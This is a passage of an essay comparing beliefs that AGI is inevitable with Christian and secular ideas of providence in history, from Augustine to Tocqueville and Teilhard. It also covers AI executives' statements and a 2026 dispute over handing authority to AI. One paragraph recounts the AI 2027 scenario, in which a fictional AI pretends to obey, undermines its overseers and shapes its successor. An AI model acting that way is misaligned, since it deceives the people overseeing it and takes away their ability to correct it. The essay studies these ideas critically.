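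Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied a larger sample of 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He coded individual sentences as supporting or opposing excessive trust in technology, and scored each text by the difference. He found some of the same habits. The dominant pro-technology story combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable, and executives often acknowledged a risk just before proposing more technology to deal with it. But the executives held a broad range of views, which became more polarised after the release of ChatGPT, and some changed their position considerably, so people who run AI companies evidently don't have to write as Altman did in 2024.

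### Predictions with an "unless" in them

Critics have found similar determinism outside the companies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared manifestos from three rival camps: MIRI's *The Problem* for those who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics concerned with AI's present harms. They concluded that all three present the future of AI as predetermined unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is giving marginalised communities power over research.

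A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal unless treated is not a fatalist, because the "unless" leaves room for choice. Likewise, none of the three manifestos passes the policy test for inevitability, because each names a policy that would change the result. All three hold that only one kind of policy would work, which may be dogmatic but isn't determinism.

Not all three camps treat AI's arrival as settled. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and DAIR holds that refusing to build a harmful system can be the right decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev used one text per camp and picked manifestos, which people write to rally support, so we should expect the texts to be somewhat stark.

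In 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach examined official AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The governments then used AI's uncertain future to argue that the state should lead. This moved the choice from whether AI would transform their countries to how they would manage it, although "AI" in such documents covers much more than AGI.

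### Making it go well

People who worry about AI also often describe their work as influencing how AGI turns out, rather than whether it arrives. OpenAI gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence" benefits all of humanity. This wording presupposes that AGI will exist, though the same statement also says "if AGI is successfully created". OpenAI is trying to build AGI, so its position differs from that of a maternity hospital, which can promise safe births without taking a view on whether people should have children because it isn't responsible for the pregnancies.

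In *On Inevitability*, Borretti claims that almost any AI safety organisation's website will say that superhuman AI is a few years away and that the organisation is working to make sure it goes right. This is a caricature, because MIRI and Evitable both want to prevent superintelligence. His more serious complaint is that people who assume superintelligence will arrive stop noticing an obvious solution.

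Borretti gives the example of an economy in which AI outcompetes people at every job and the government supports them by taxing the machines. Such a government would no longer need its citizens' work, so it would have little reason to educate them, or perhaps to keep them at all. They couldn't strike, and they couldn't rebel with an AI watching each of them. People who think superintelligence is inevitable respond by proposing laws and institutions to protect democracy. Borretti thinks no law would hold for long against a government with nothing to gain from its people, so his answer is to avoid building superintelligence. He may underrate institutions, which do sometimes restrain governments that would gain from ignoring them. But someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming won't compare the two answers. Borretti concedes that if the only alternative is death, it is rational to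 keep searching for a solution that looks impossible.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved the choice from whether AGI arrives to how it turns out while asking for more democracy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he recalled that he and Amodei had felt at OpenAI that the path to transformative AI was "laid out ahead of us". He described himself as optimistic and deeply afraid, and said that success wasn't certain. He defined technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, and optimists as people who think it can be built and might come soon. These definitions include no separate category for people who think AGI can be built but shouldn't be.

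Clark then said that the rest of the world would want, and deserved, a vote. He urged the public to force companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and publish what they know about misaligned systems. These demands would help people decide how companies develop AI, but none of them is a vote on whether to develop it. Clark did allow that public debate could lead to "far more drastic policy changes". He also said that AI would keep improving "as long as we give it the resources it needs", and that the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year. AI's progress therefore depends on large yearly spending, which people can stop.

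The scenario *AI 2027* puts the decisive choice very late. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its research, and its systems surpass human programmers, then human researchers, then everyone, with only months between each step. By the time the company has to decide whether to keep going or slow down, it has already built Agent-4, which pretends to obey, quietly undermines the people overseeing it and prepares to shape its own successor. The story then splits into an ending in which nearly everyone dies and one in which life becomes wonderful. But the decisions that led to Agent-4, such as letting AI systems do most of the research, are part of the background.

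The scenario's writers could fairly reply that they were forecasting events, not recommending them, and that a story has to branch somewhere. A third ending, in which governments stopped OpenBrain before it built Agent-4, might have been less likely, but it would have shown readers that there was an earlier choice to make.

### Putting effort where it can change something

People who work on how AGI turns out have a good defence that doesn't depend on AGI being certain. Effort is wasted on things that will happen anyway, so it should go where it can make a difference.

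The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, gives a version of this principle in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He judges the long-term value of bringing something about by its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency. By contingency he means roughly how far it depends on the actions of a few people, without which it would not have happened soon. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë hadn't. Agriculture is much less contingent, because several societies developed it independently. MacAskill's definition is narrower than Ben-Menahem's, which covers sensitivity to any initial conditions.

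By MacAskill's standard, stopping one company from building AGI achieves little if a rival builds it six months later, but changing the values of the first superintelligence might affect the world for a very long time.

A simple calculation makes the case more exact. Let a good outcome from AGI be worth 100, a bad one −100 and no AGI 0. Suppose that AGI has a 95 per cent chance of arriving, and that if it does, the outcome has a 40 per cent chance of being good and a 60 per cent chance of being bad. The expected value is then

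0.95 × (0.40 × 100 − 0.60 × 100) = 0.95 × (−20) = −19

Safety work that raised the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 45 per cent would raise the expected value from −19 to 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5, a gain of 9.5. A campaign that cut the chance of arrival from 95 to 85 per cent would raise it to 0.85 × (−20) = −17, a gain of 2. The safety work does almost five times as much good, although it changes a probability by half as much. This is because turning a bad outcome into a good one is worth 200, while preventing AGI only replaces an average result of −20 with 0.

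The ranking isn't fixed, however:

| What changes | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −19 | 0 |
| Chance of a good outcome rises from 40% to 45% | −9.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance of arrival falls from 95% to 85% | −17 | 2 |
| Chance of arrival falls from 95% to 35% | −7 | 12 |
| Chance of arrival falls from 95% to 85%, and the delay raises the chance of a good outcome to 45% | −8.5 | 10.5 |

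Prevention does more than the safety work once it cuts the chance of arrival by more than half, to below 47.5 per cent. That is a large cut, but the treaty in the earlier invented example would be enough, because it took 60 percentage points off the chance of superintelligence by 2035.

Slowing AGI down can improve its outcome even if it remains just as likely to arrive. If AGI is still 95 per cent likely to arrive, but an extra five years give researchers time to raise the chance of a good outcome to 45 per cent, the gain is 9.5, the same as from the safety work. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* allows for a slowdown, saying that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI gets closer to improving itself.

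The values matter as much as the probabilities. If extinction is ten times as bad as a good outcome is good, so that a bad outcome is worth −1,000, the average result of building AGI falls to −560. Cutting the chance of arrival by ten points then gains 56, and raising the chance of a good outcome by five points gains about 52, so prevention is slightly better. An accelerationist who gives a good outcome a 90 per cent chance would think prevention did harm. For MIRI, which is close to certain of catastrophe, raising the chance of a good outcome by five points may not be possible.

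The calculation also leaves out how much effort each result would take. Nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a good outcome five percentage points more likely, or how many campaigners and diplomats to make AGI ten points less likely. Individuals can reasonably choose safety research because they are good at it. But if everyone in the field reasons this way, hardly anyone will find out whether the likelihood of AGI arriving could have been changed.

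### Changing the order

Some people try to influence AGI's arrival without preventing it. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. People might, for example, finish vaccines against engineered viruses before the tools for making such viruses become cheap.

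Trying to change when technologies arrive is a middle position between accepting whatever arrives and trying to stop it for good. It is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because it affects only the timing. For example, if superintelligence would arrive in 2032 and a reliable way to control it in 2036, there would be four dangerous years. People could avoid them by delaying superintelligence by four years, by developing the method of control four years sooner, or by doing two years of each.

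The position requires that two inventions can come in either order, at least where neither depends on the other. Drago's example of computer defences coming before tools of attack suggests that this is sometimes possible. AI is a difficult case because the two kinds of technology are hard to separate. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, which attracts more investment. Work meant to close the gap could therefore make both advanced AI and the means of controlling it arrive sooner.

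*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes a plan now under discussion among AI safety supporters, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, the responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander wants to keep this plan possible, so he opposes the view that researchers who think their company is reckless should resign and warn the public.

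Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to win the AI race. In both, those who consider themselves the good side speed up to gain time to do good later. Plan C also reverses Bostrom's order by putting the dangerous technology before the protection. It could still be the best available choice if the rivals can't be slowed. But that depends on the argument from competition, and a rush by the leaders makes their rivals harder to slow.

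### Whether people can still choose afterwards

All of these plans assume that people will still be able to affect the outcome when AGI or superintelligence arrives, or will have settled it well beforehand. By autumn 2026 some people in the industry doubted this. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who told her that "we cannot stop" superintelligence. He saw no alternative to rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't want this, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. He saw much of the outcome as inevitable, as well as the arrival of superintelligence.

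Others think such a handover could be good. Teslo quotes Alexander's suggestion that if people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned with them, they might simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". That would be a choice, but perhaps the last important one people made. Teslo asks how anyone could know the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented.

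In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against the idea that AI will inevitably run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that the industry had largely accepted this future because people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good. He argued that someone told five or ten years earlier what AI could do in 2026 would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there was. He conceded that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. A note in *The Silent Consensus*, the essay Ball (2026) adapted from the lecture, says that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

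Ball's evidence shows that people adapt more slowly than machines improve, but this delay may not last. He mostly did not address whether AGI would arrive. He rejected the idea that machines must take charge once they are cleverer than people, but he did not deny that they would become cleverer.

The argument became public on 25 November, when Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She relied on unnamed sources for these discussions, but also quoted Amodei's public remarks. In February he had said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic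 spokesperson said that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies had already taken the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026).

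Amodei rejected the Axios account the same day, but Axios stood by its story. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro explains that Amodei thought Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

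His distinction is real, and it fits the remark about life-critical cases if he meant things like driving. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address the earlier remarks, though he pointed to other essays and interviews where he had defended democratic oversight. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Whatever Amodei privately believes, people could also lose control of society without ever voting to give it up, if AI makes enough separate decisions in hospitals, laboratories, armies and markets.

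Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of the companies has an answer. He writes that most of their leaders know a handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people can't treat its arrival as settled and leave their choices for later, because whether they still have those choices depends on whether it is built.

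Amodei's reply partly supported the same conclusion. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times, so such a limit would affect how companies build their next models. It would also give people some control over when superintelligence arrives, and possibly over whether it does.

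## Providence in history and the dispute over its secular successors

Christian writers long ago explained how history could have a fixed end while people remained responsible for their actions. Their doctrine of providence has five main parts: God directs history; history has an end that nobody can change; people's acts serve God's purpose, whether or not they know it; some events are signs of that purpose; and the good that God finally brings about justifies him in allowing evil. Writers who accept all five can still disagree about how much of the plan anyone can see.

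After the Goths sacked Rome in 410, many pagans blamed the Romans for abandoning their old gods. Augustine replied in *City of God* that those gods hadn't given Rome its empire. He also denied that the empire arose by chance, meaning without a cause or intelligible order, or by fate, meaning by necessity regardless of what God and people will. He concluded that divine providence establishes human kingdoms.

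Most people in Augustine's day took "fate" to mean the influence of the stars. He objected that twins, conceived at the same moment, often lead quite different lives. The Roman astrologer Nigidius had explained such differences with a potter's wheel. He spun it hard and struck it twice with ink, as fast as he could, and when it stopped the two marks were far apart. He argued that the heavens also turn so fast that even twins are born under different skies. Augustine replied that if such tiny intervals matter, astrologers can't predict anything for other people either, since they never time a birth that precisely.

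For Augustine, history ends with the last judgement, followed by eternal punishment for the wicked and eternal happiness for the saints. He is much less sure what God intends by the events before it. He points out that God gave power to both Augustus and Nero, and to both the Christian emperor Constantine and Julian, who abandoned Christianity. God's reasons are just, but people can't see them, so Rome's success doesn't show that God approved of Rome. Augustine does, however, treat fulfilled prophecy as evidence of God's intentions. *Divine Providence, History, and Progress in Augustine's City of God* quotes a sermon urging doubters to notice how much of what they now see was written down beforehand.

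Augustine also held that when God created people whose wickedness he foresaw, he already knew what good use he would make of it. He thought evil sets off the good in history as antitheses set off a poem. He expected God to judge the guilty after death, and without that judgement his view would offer victims little comfort. Later philosophers who kept the idea that evil serves the good in history but dropped divine judgement therefore had more difficulty justifying the victims' suffering.

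### Bossuet's empires

Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet claimed to see far more of God's plan than Augustine had. According to New Advent, he tutored the eldest son of Louis XIV from 1670 to 1681 and wrote a history of the world for him. In that history, *Discours sur l'histoire universelle* (1681), Bossuet explained what God had used each ancient empire for. In his account, the Assyrians and Babylonians punished the Jews, the Persians restored them to their land, and Alexander protected them. Rome joined so many lands and seas under one government that the gospel could travel easily. Even when Roman emperors persecuted the Church, he wrote, they only made its faith more visible.

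None of these rulers intended any of this. Alexander didn't think he was working for his generals, who divided his empire among themselves. Brutus filled the Romans with a love of liberty that grew so extreme it led to a harsher tyranny than the one he had overthrown. Bossuet concludes that every human power serves designs other than its own, and that what looks like chance to us is part of a plan we don't see as a whole.

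Yet he didn't think God usually acts by miracle. Apart from a few extraordinary strokes, he says, every great change has had causes in earlier centuries, and the historian's job is to find them. He compares the struggle between nations to a game in which luck seems to decide each round but the most skilful player wins in the long run. He explains Rome's victory over Carthage partly by the difference between citizen soldiers and hired ones, much as a modern historian might. In his view, God's plan works through such causes, so no ordinary discovery about Rome or Carthage could count against it.

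His evidence for the plan came from scripture, in which the prophets named the Persian king Cyrus two hundred years before his birth and foretold the order in which the empires would fall. Bossuet inferred that God treats all other kingdoms as he treated these. Augustine had warned against this step, and Bossuet's work shows why, because reading events as signs let him flatter his employer and blame the victims of a massacre. He assured his pupil that the prophets had foretold the kings of France more clearly than any others, and he presented Rome's slaughter of the Jews as God's vengeance for the crucifixion.

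### Fate, foreknowledge and predestination

Some ancient philosophers used "fate" for the whole chain of causes, which they said depends on God's will. Augustine saw no need to argue with them over the word, though he would have preferred another. Boethius, a Roman statesman, kept the word but distinguished it from providence. In *The Consolation of Philosophy*, written in about 524 while he awaited execution, providence is the whole plan as it exists at once in God's mind, and fate is the same plan as it unfolds in time. A builder likewise has the whole house in mind before laying the bricks in order.

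Augustine and Boethius thought that God brings about the end partly through what people do, so fate in Boethius's sense isn't fatalism. Cicero had feared that if anyone knows the future, nobody is free, so he denied that anyone knows it. Augustine answered that God foreknows that we will act by our own will. Boethius added that God is outside time and sees every moment as present, and seeing a man walk doesn't force him to walk.

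This is a good answer about foreknowledge but a weaker one about providence. A spectator only watches the man walk, whereas the God of Bossuet's history arranged the causes that led him to walk. Theologians have argued ever since about how much freedom that leaves the man.

Predestination, which Thomas Aquinas treated as one part of providence, concerns God's choice of the people he will save. John Calvin held that God has also destined the rest to damnation, without regard to anything they would do. Other Christians have held that God offers salvation to everyone and that each person can refuse it. On their view the last judgement is certain to come but its outcome for any particular person is still open, whereas Calvin held that God settled both long ago.

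### Nature and reason as directors

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant gave nature the role that Bossuet had given to God. He argued that the selfishness of rulers who aren't especially good could guarantee lasting peace among their states. Wars had driven people into every region of the earth, even the Arctic, and fear of their neighbours had made them form states and submit to laws. Even a nation of devils could set up a state, Kant wrote, provided they were intelligent, since each devil would want laws that restrained the others. He thought that differences of language and religion prevented any single ruler from absorbing all the other states, and that trade gave every government a selfish reason to avoid war.

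Kant said this arrangement could be called providence, but he thought "nature" a more modest word for something whose purposes we can't know. His guarantee doesn't allow anyone to predict when peace will come. It shows only that peace isn't an idle dream, so people have a duty to work for it. This is a weaker claim than most people would expect from a guarantee, which perhaps helps Kant, because Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in the summer of 1914.

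G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on the philosophy of history in Berlin from 1822, was more confident. He held that reason governs the world and that history is the growth of freedom and of people's awareness of it. He thought reason works through human passions, and he called this the cunning of reason. Julius Caesar, for example, set out to save his position and defeat his enemies, and in doing so ended the Roman Republic, which Hegel thought had to end for history to move on. The change lasted after Caesar's enemies killed him.

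Hegel called his philosophy of history a theodicy, a justification of God in the face of evil, although he also called history a slaughter-bench. Augustine had expected God to judge the killers, but Hegel's account offers their victims little beyond the advance of freedom, mostly for other people. Hegel was also less of a prophet than his reputation suggests. He thought philosophers understand an age only when it is nearly over, which means they can explain why Caesar was necessary but can't predict what must happen next.

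### Tocqueville's providential fact

In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), Tocqueville applied the idea of providence to a single change that was still under way, the spread of "equality of conditions". EDSITEment, an American website for teachers, points out that he never quite defines the phrase. Broadly, it refers to a society in which birth no longer fixes a person's rank. He means more by it than democratic government, because he says it also shapes people's opinions and feelings.

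Tocqueville was a French aristocrat, and his evidence is mostly French. Seven hundred years before he wrote, a few families owned the land and ruled everyone on it. Then the clergy opened its ranks to rich and poor men alike, so someone born a serf could sit as a priest among nobles. Kings needed lawyers, and merchants grew rich enough to matter in politics. Nobody could buy a noble title in the eleventh century, but by the thirteenth people could. The Crusades killed nobles and broke up their estates, firearms made a peasant the equal of a knight in battle, and printing brought the same information to both. Tocqueville claims that in every fifty-year period from the eleventh century on, French nobles lost social standing and commoners gained it.

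Many of the people who advanced equality did not want it. Nobles gave the common people political rights to weaken the king, and kings raised the standing of the common people to weaken the nobles. Friends and enemies of equality had all been "blind instruments in the hands of God". The advance of equality was therefore a "providential fact", with the marks of a divine decree. It was universal and lasting, it constantly escaped human interference, and every event and every person helped it along.

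Bossuet had needed prophets to tell him what God intended, but Tocqueville thought he could do without them. He argues that nobody needs a special revelation to know that the planets follow the orbits God gave them, and that a tendency that has lasted for centuries is just as good a sign of God's will.

This was partly a message to French conservatives. According to the essay *Alexis de Tocqueville*, many of them believed that the democratic revolutions had broken with the whole providential order. Tocqueville told them that the revolution was the providential order. He argued that trying to stop democracy meant resisting God, and that nations could only make the best of what God had given them.

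Tocqueville wrote that the movement towards democracy was too strong to stop but "not yet so rapid that it cannot be guided", though it might soon become so. He thought France had wasted its chance to guide it, and so had got democracy without the laws, ideas and habits that would have made it beneficial. The country's most powerful and educated people had never tried to direct democracy, and he compared it to a child left to grow up on the streets. When it suddenly took power, they first worshipped it and then tried to destroy it, and never taught it how to govern. On this view, resisting something unstoppable is worse than useless, because it uses up the time in which people could have guided it.

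Tocqueville most feared a new and gentle kind of despotism. He imagines a crowd of people, all alike and absorbed in small pleasures, under an immense power that looks after their needs and keeps them in perpetual childhood. Without tormenting anyone, it covers society with a net of small rules until nobody has the energy to act without permission. The people may even elect this power, leaving their dependence just long enough to choose a master. To prevent this, Tocqueville recommended elected local bodies, voluntary associations, independent courts and, above all, a free press. He wanted to draw liberty from the equal society "in which God has placed us" and saw no point in trying to restore the aristocracy.

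At the end of the second volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville attacks the belief that race, climate or earlier events control what nations do, calling it false and cowardly. He writes that Providence has drawn a circle around each person and nation that they can't leave, but that they are powerful and free inside it. In his view, the nations of his time can't prevent equality, but it "depends upon themselves" whether equality leads them to servitude or freedom, to knowledge or barbarism.

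Tocqueville had trouble saying what providence had fixed and what it left to human choice. Near the end of the book, he writes that nobody can ever found an aristocracy again. Earlier in the same volume, however, he warns that factory owners may be turning into one, and that if permanent inequality ever returns, it will come through them. If he was right about that, the arrival of equality wasn't quite as settled as he says in the introduction.

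Tocqueville had better grounds for his claim about the outcome. In 1848, after another revolution removed the last French king, he reprinted his words about the providential fact in a new edition of *Democracy in America*. That December, French men of every class elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte president. Three years later Bonaparte seized absolute power, briefly jailed Tocqueville and other members of parliament, and held a vote in which the people overwhelmingly approved his rule.

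By 1835, providential history therefore already had a form in which the arrival was fixed but the outcome was open. Few writers have insisted more than Tocqueville that people must still choose between a good and a bad result, so insisting on this doesn't mean a writer has left providence behind. It doesn't make a writer religious either. Tocqueville could treat a long trend as a decree because he believed God had decreed it. If one takes God out of his argument, the seven hundred years of French history remain, but one loses the reason to expect the eighth century to be like the others.

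### Löwith and Blumenberg

Karl Löwith thought that modern believers in progress were still relying on that decree without admitting it. *Meaning in History* (1949) works backwards from Marx and Hegel through Voltaire and Bossuet to Augustine and the Bible. Löwith argued that the ancient Greeks saw history as a repeating cycle of rises and falls and never asked what the whole of it was for. People began to ask that only when Jews and Christians came to expect a final fulfilment. Modern philosophers stopped believing in God but still expected the fulfilment. In Marx, for example, Löwith found a chosen people (the working class), a last great conflict and a kingdom of freedom after it.

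Löwith thought the early Christians had hoped for salvation from God and expected very little from politics. In his view, modern people had moved that hope into history itself, where nothing could justify it, so the secular version was less well founded than the religious one. He did not, however, want to revive Bossuet's providential account of history.

Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964, and at greater length in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He pointed out that "secularization" first meant the state's seizure of Church property. By analogy, he argued, anyone who accuses modern thinkers of taking a Christian idea ought to show that the idea is the same one, that it belonged to Christianity, and that they took it. He thought the charge failed the first of these tests because progress and Christian eschatology are different ideas. In eschatology, God breaks into history from outside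 and ends it, whereas progress comes from gradual human effort within history and need never end.

Blumenberg also thought that the idea of progress had its own origins. Astronomers had learned that by correcting one another's measurements over centuries, they could make discoveries that would take longer than one lifetime. Writers in seventeenth-century France had begun to deny that ancient literature was a perfect model. These were modest ideas with good evidence behind them. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, explains in Noema that Blumenberg thought the failure of Christian prophecy also contributed. As the world repeatedly failed to end, people gradually came to see history as something they were making themselves.

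Blumenberg used the term "reoccupation" to explain why progress came to sound so much like salvation. Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole is for, and they went on asking after they stopped accepting the Christian answer. Progress was the nearest available idea, so they stretched it to answer the question. Moynihan illustrates the habit with Bertrand Russell, an atheist who was still miserable at the thought that the universe would one day run down and make all human effort pointless. Moynihan remarks that people can feel cheated of a lasting purpose only if part of them still believes they were owed one.

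Löwith and Blumenberg would need different evidence. Löwith needs to show that the modern idea of history resembles the biblical one in overall shape and that a line of writers passed that shape down. It would count against him if a people with no biblical tradition had independently come to see history as moving towards a final goal. Blumenberg needs to show that the modern idea had other sources and that the religious-sounding part was a later extension. It would undermine his case if the grand claims about the end of history had come before the modest ones about astronomy.

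The Marquis de Condorcet's sketch of human progress, published in 1795, offers some support to both Löwith and Blumenberg. Condorcet divided history into ten stages and predicted that in the last, still to come, people would be free, equal and longer-lived. He wrote the sketch while hiding from the revolutionaries who wanted to arrest him, and said that the thought of this future consoled him for the injustice around him. Löwith could cite this as strong evidence that belief in progress had taken the place of faith in providence. But Condorcet was also a mathematician who knew the sciences at first hand, and he argued from their growth, which has continued. Blumenberg could say that Condorcet had good reason to expect more science and much less reason to expect that it would make people just.

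I think Blumenberg has the stronger argument, mainly because he can explain both halves of a book like Condorcet's. Löwith replied in 1968 that he had never meant a literal transfer of property, only that biblical faith had made it possible for people to think of progress at all. That claim is more plausible, but it is a much weaker accusation than the one Blumenberg attacked.

Moynihan applies the dispute to AI and mostly follows Blumenberg. He finds the stretching that Blumenberg described in the hope that an AGI aligned with human values would give history a final, perfect state. In his view, history will go on as long as there are reasoning beings to change their minds. He doesn't think fear of human extinction is belief in the apocalypse under another name, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction would leave a universe with nobody to care about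 morality. But he thinks such a large idea easily attracts old religious expectations, and admits that he probably gave in to them in the conclusion of his own book on the history of extinction.

### Trends, laws and responsibility

Karl Popper's objection to historical inevitability doesn't depend on where the idea came from. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of fascist and communist belief in laws of historical destiny, and argued in it that there are no such laws. A law of nature holds whenever certain conditions are met, while a trend only describes what has happened in some place over some period. Popper argued that people who prophesy from trends forget to ask about the conditions that sustain them, and that a trend that has lasted for thousands of years can change within a decade if those conditions change.

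Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that great wealth was tending to disappear and small fortunes to multiply. The economists Thomas Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal later found from French estate records that wealth became more concentrated during the nineteenth century and stayed so until the First World War. Legal privilege didn't come back, so one part of "equality of conditions" continued while another reversed, although the two had seemed to be a single movement for seven centuries.

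A defender of inevitability can accept Popper's distinction between laws and trends and still argue that some trends are nearly as reliable as laws. This requires naming the conditions that keep a trend going and showing that people couldn't or wouldn't remove them. Popper allowed that we can explain trends in this way. Tocqueville named some of these conditions, including trade, property other than land, and the growing usefulness of knowledge. No European government was likely to abolish them, but he was wrong about what they would lead to. The reply works, but it replaces a prophecy about the whole of history with a series of smaller claims that people can check.

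In *Historical Inevitability* (1954), Isaiah Berlin objected on moral grounds to the idea that vast impersonal forces make everything happen. If they do, nobody could have acted otherwise, and it makes no sense to blame Caesar or Robespierre. Berlin didn't claim to have proved that such forces don't exist. He said that anyone who believed in them would have to give up most of what we say about one another. He noticed that the believers never did, and suspected that they liked the doctrine because it gave them an excuse.

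But an event can be inevitable even if no individual's part in it is. Suppose that the other assassins in Sarajevo would certainly have killed Franz Ferdinand if Gavrilo Princip had gone home. The archduke's death was then inevitable, but Princip was still guilty of it because he could have gone home and chose not to. Christian writers had always needed a distinction like this. Augustine thought that God put wicked acts to good use but would still punish the people who committed them. If historical forces also determined Princip's decision, his guilt depends on whether people can be responsible for acts that earlier causes determined, which philosophers still dispute.

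This answers Berlin's argument about blame, but not his suspicion about excuses, which Tocqueville shared. In 1840 Tocqueville complained about modern historians who explain everything by general causes. He wrote that the ancient historians had taught people how to command, while the modern ones taught them little except how to obey. Yet he had told his own readers to obey on one matter, the coming of equality.

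## Where AGI narratives match providential history and where they do not

AGI narratives contain some, but not all, of the five parts of providence: a director, a fixed end, unwitting helpers, signs of a purpose, and a good that justifies the evil. The closest match comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a priest who died in 1955, the year computer scientists coined the term "artificial intelligence".

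### Teilhard and Kurzweil

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, carried stretchers in the First World War. Thomas Moynihan writes in Noema that one night around the end of 1917, Teilhard watched the moon rise over the trenches and thought that the Earth would one day be just as white and still. Teilhard came to believe that intelligence would escape this fate by leaving humanity behind, which would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

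Thirty years later Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, argued that people were forming a layer of collective thought around the planet, which included schools, libraries, radio and the new electronic computers. He believed all the machines on earth were growing into a single mechanism, the equipment of a planetary brain, to which people contributed "almost without knowing it".

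Teilhard read the unemployment of his day as a sign of this. Machines had put tens of millions out of work, which horrified economists but reassured him. He argued that evolution had always freed minds by making lower functions, such as digestion, automatic, so the workers whom machines had replaced could now take up research. He called finding them industrial jobs again "a biological absurdity". Bossuet had similarly treated the persecution of the early Church as a misfortune that served God's plan.

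Teilhard de Chardin's *The Directions and Conditions of the Future* (1948) named three trends that he thought nothing could stop: the unification of society, the spread of machinery and the growth of thought. He argued that because population was rising on a planet of fixed size, people had to organise themselves ever more closely. He wrote that it would be easier to stop the earth from turning than to prevent this.

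Yet he didn't think success was assured. People might run out of food, or fail to manage human heredity, for which he recommended eugenics. They might also unite by force, as totalitarian states had tried to do, and so turn individuals into machines. He thought unification was certain, but that it would be worth having only if people learned to love one another. Tocqueville had made a similar argument about equality, and Amodei now makes one about powerful AI.

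Teilhard was still willing to bet on a good result, because of what he called the "infallibility of large numbers". With so many people searching, humanity couldn't fail to find the right road. This works only if the searches are separate. Suppose that a hundred independent societies each have a 5 per cent chance of finding the road. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

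A single unified society has only the original 5 per cent chance, unless it can survive failure and try again. The unification that Teilhard thought inevitable would therefore weaken his main reason for expecting it to go well.

In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he also argued that people won't go on working for the future if they think it ends in nothing, and that without their effort evolution would stall, even among "mountains of coal". He concluded that some part of consciousness must survive forever, unless the world is destined to fail. But he gave no good reason to rule out a world that fails, since people's need for a hope doesn't show that it is true.

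Teilhard acknowledged that his certainty about humanity's success came from faith and not from science. He wrote that only a Christian can be certain of it, because Christ has already risen. In *The Christian Phenomenon* (1955), the epilogue to his best-known book, Christ is both the centre and the end of history.

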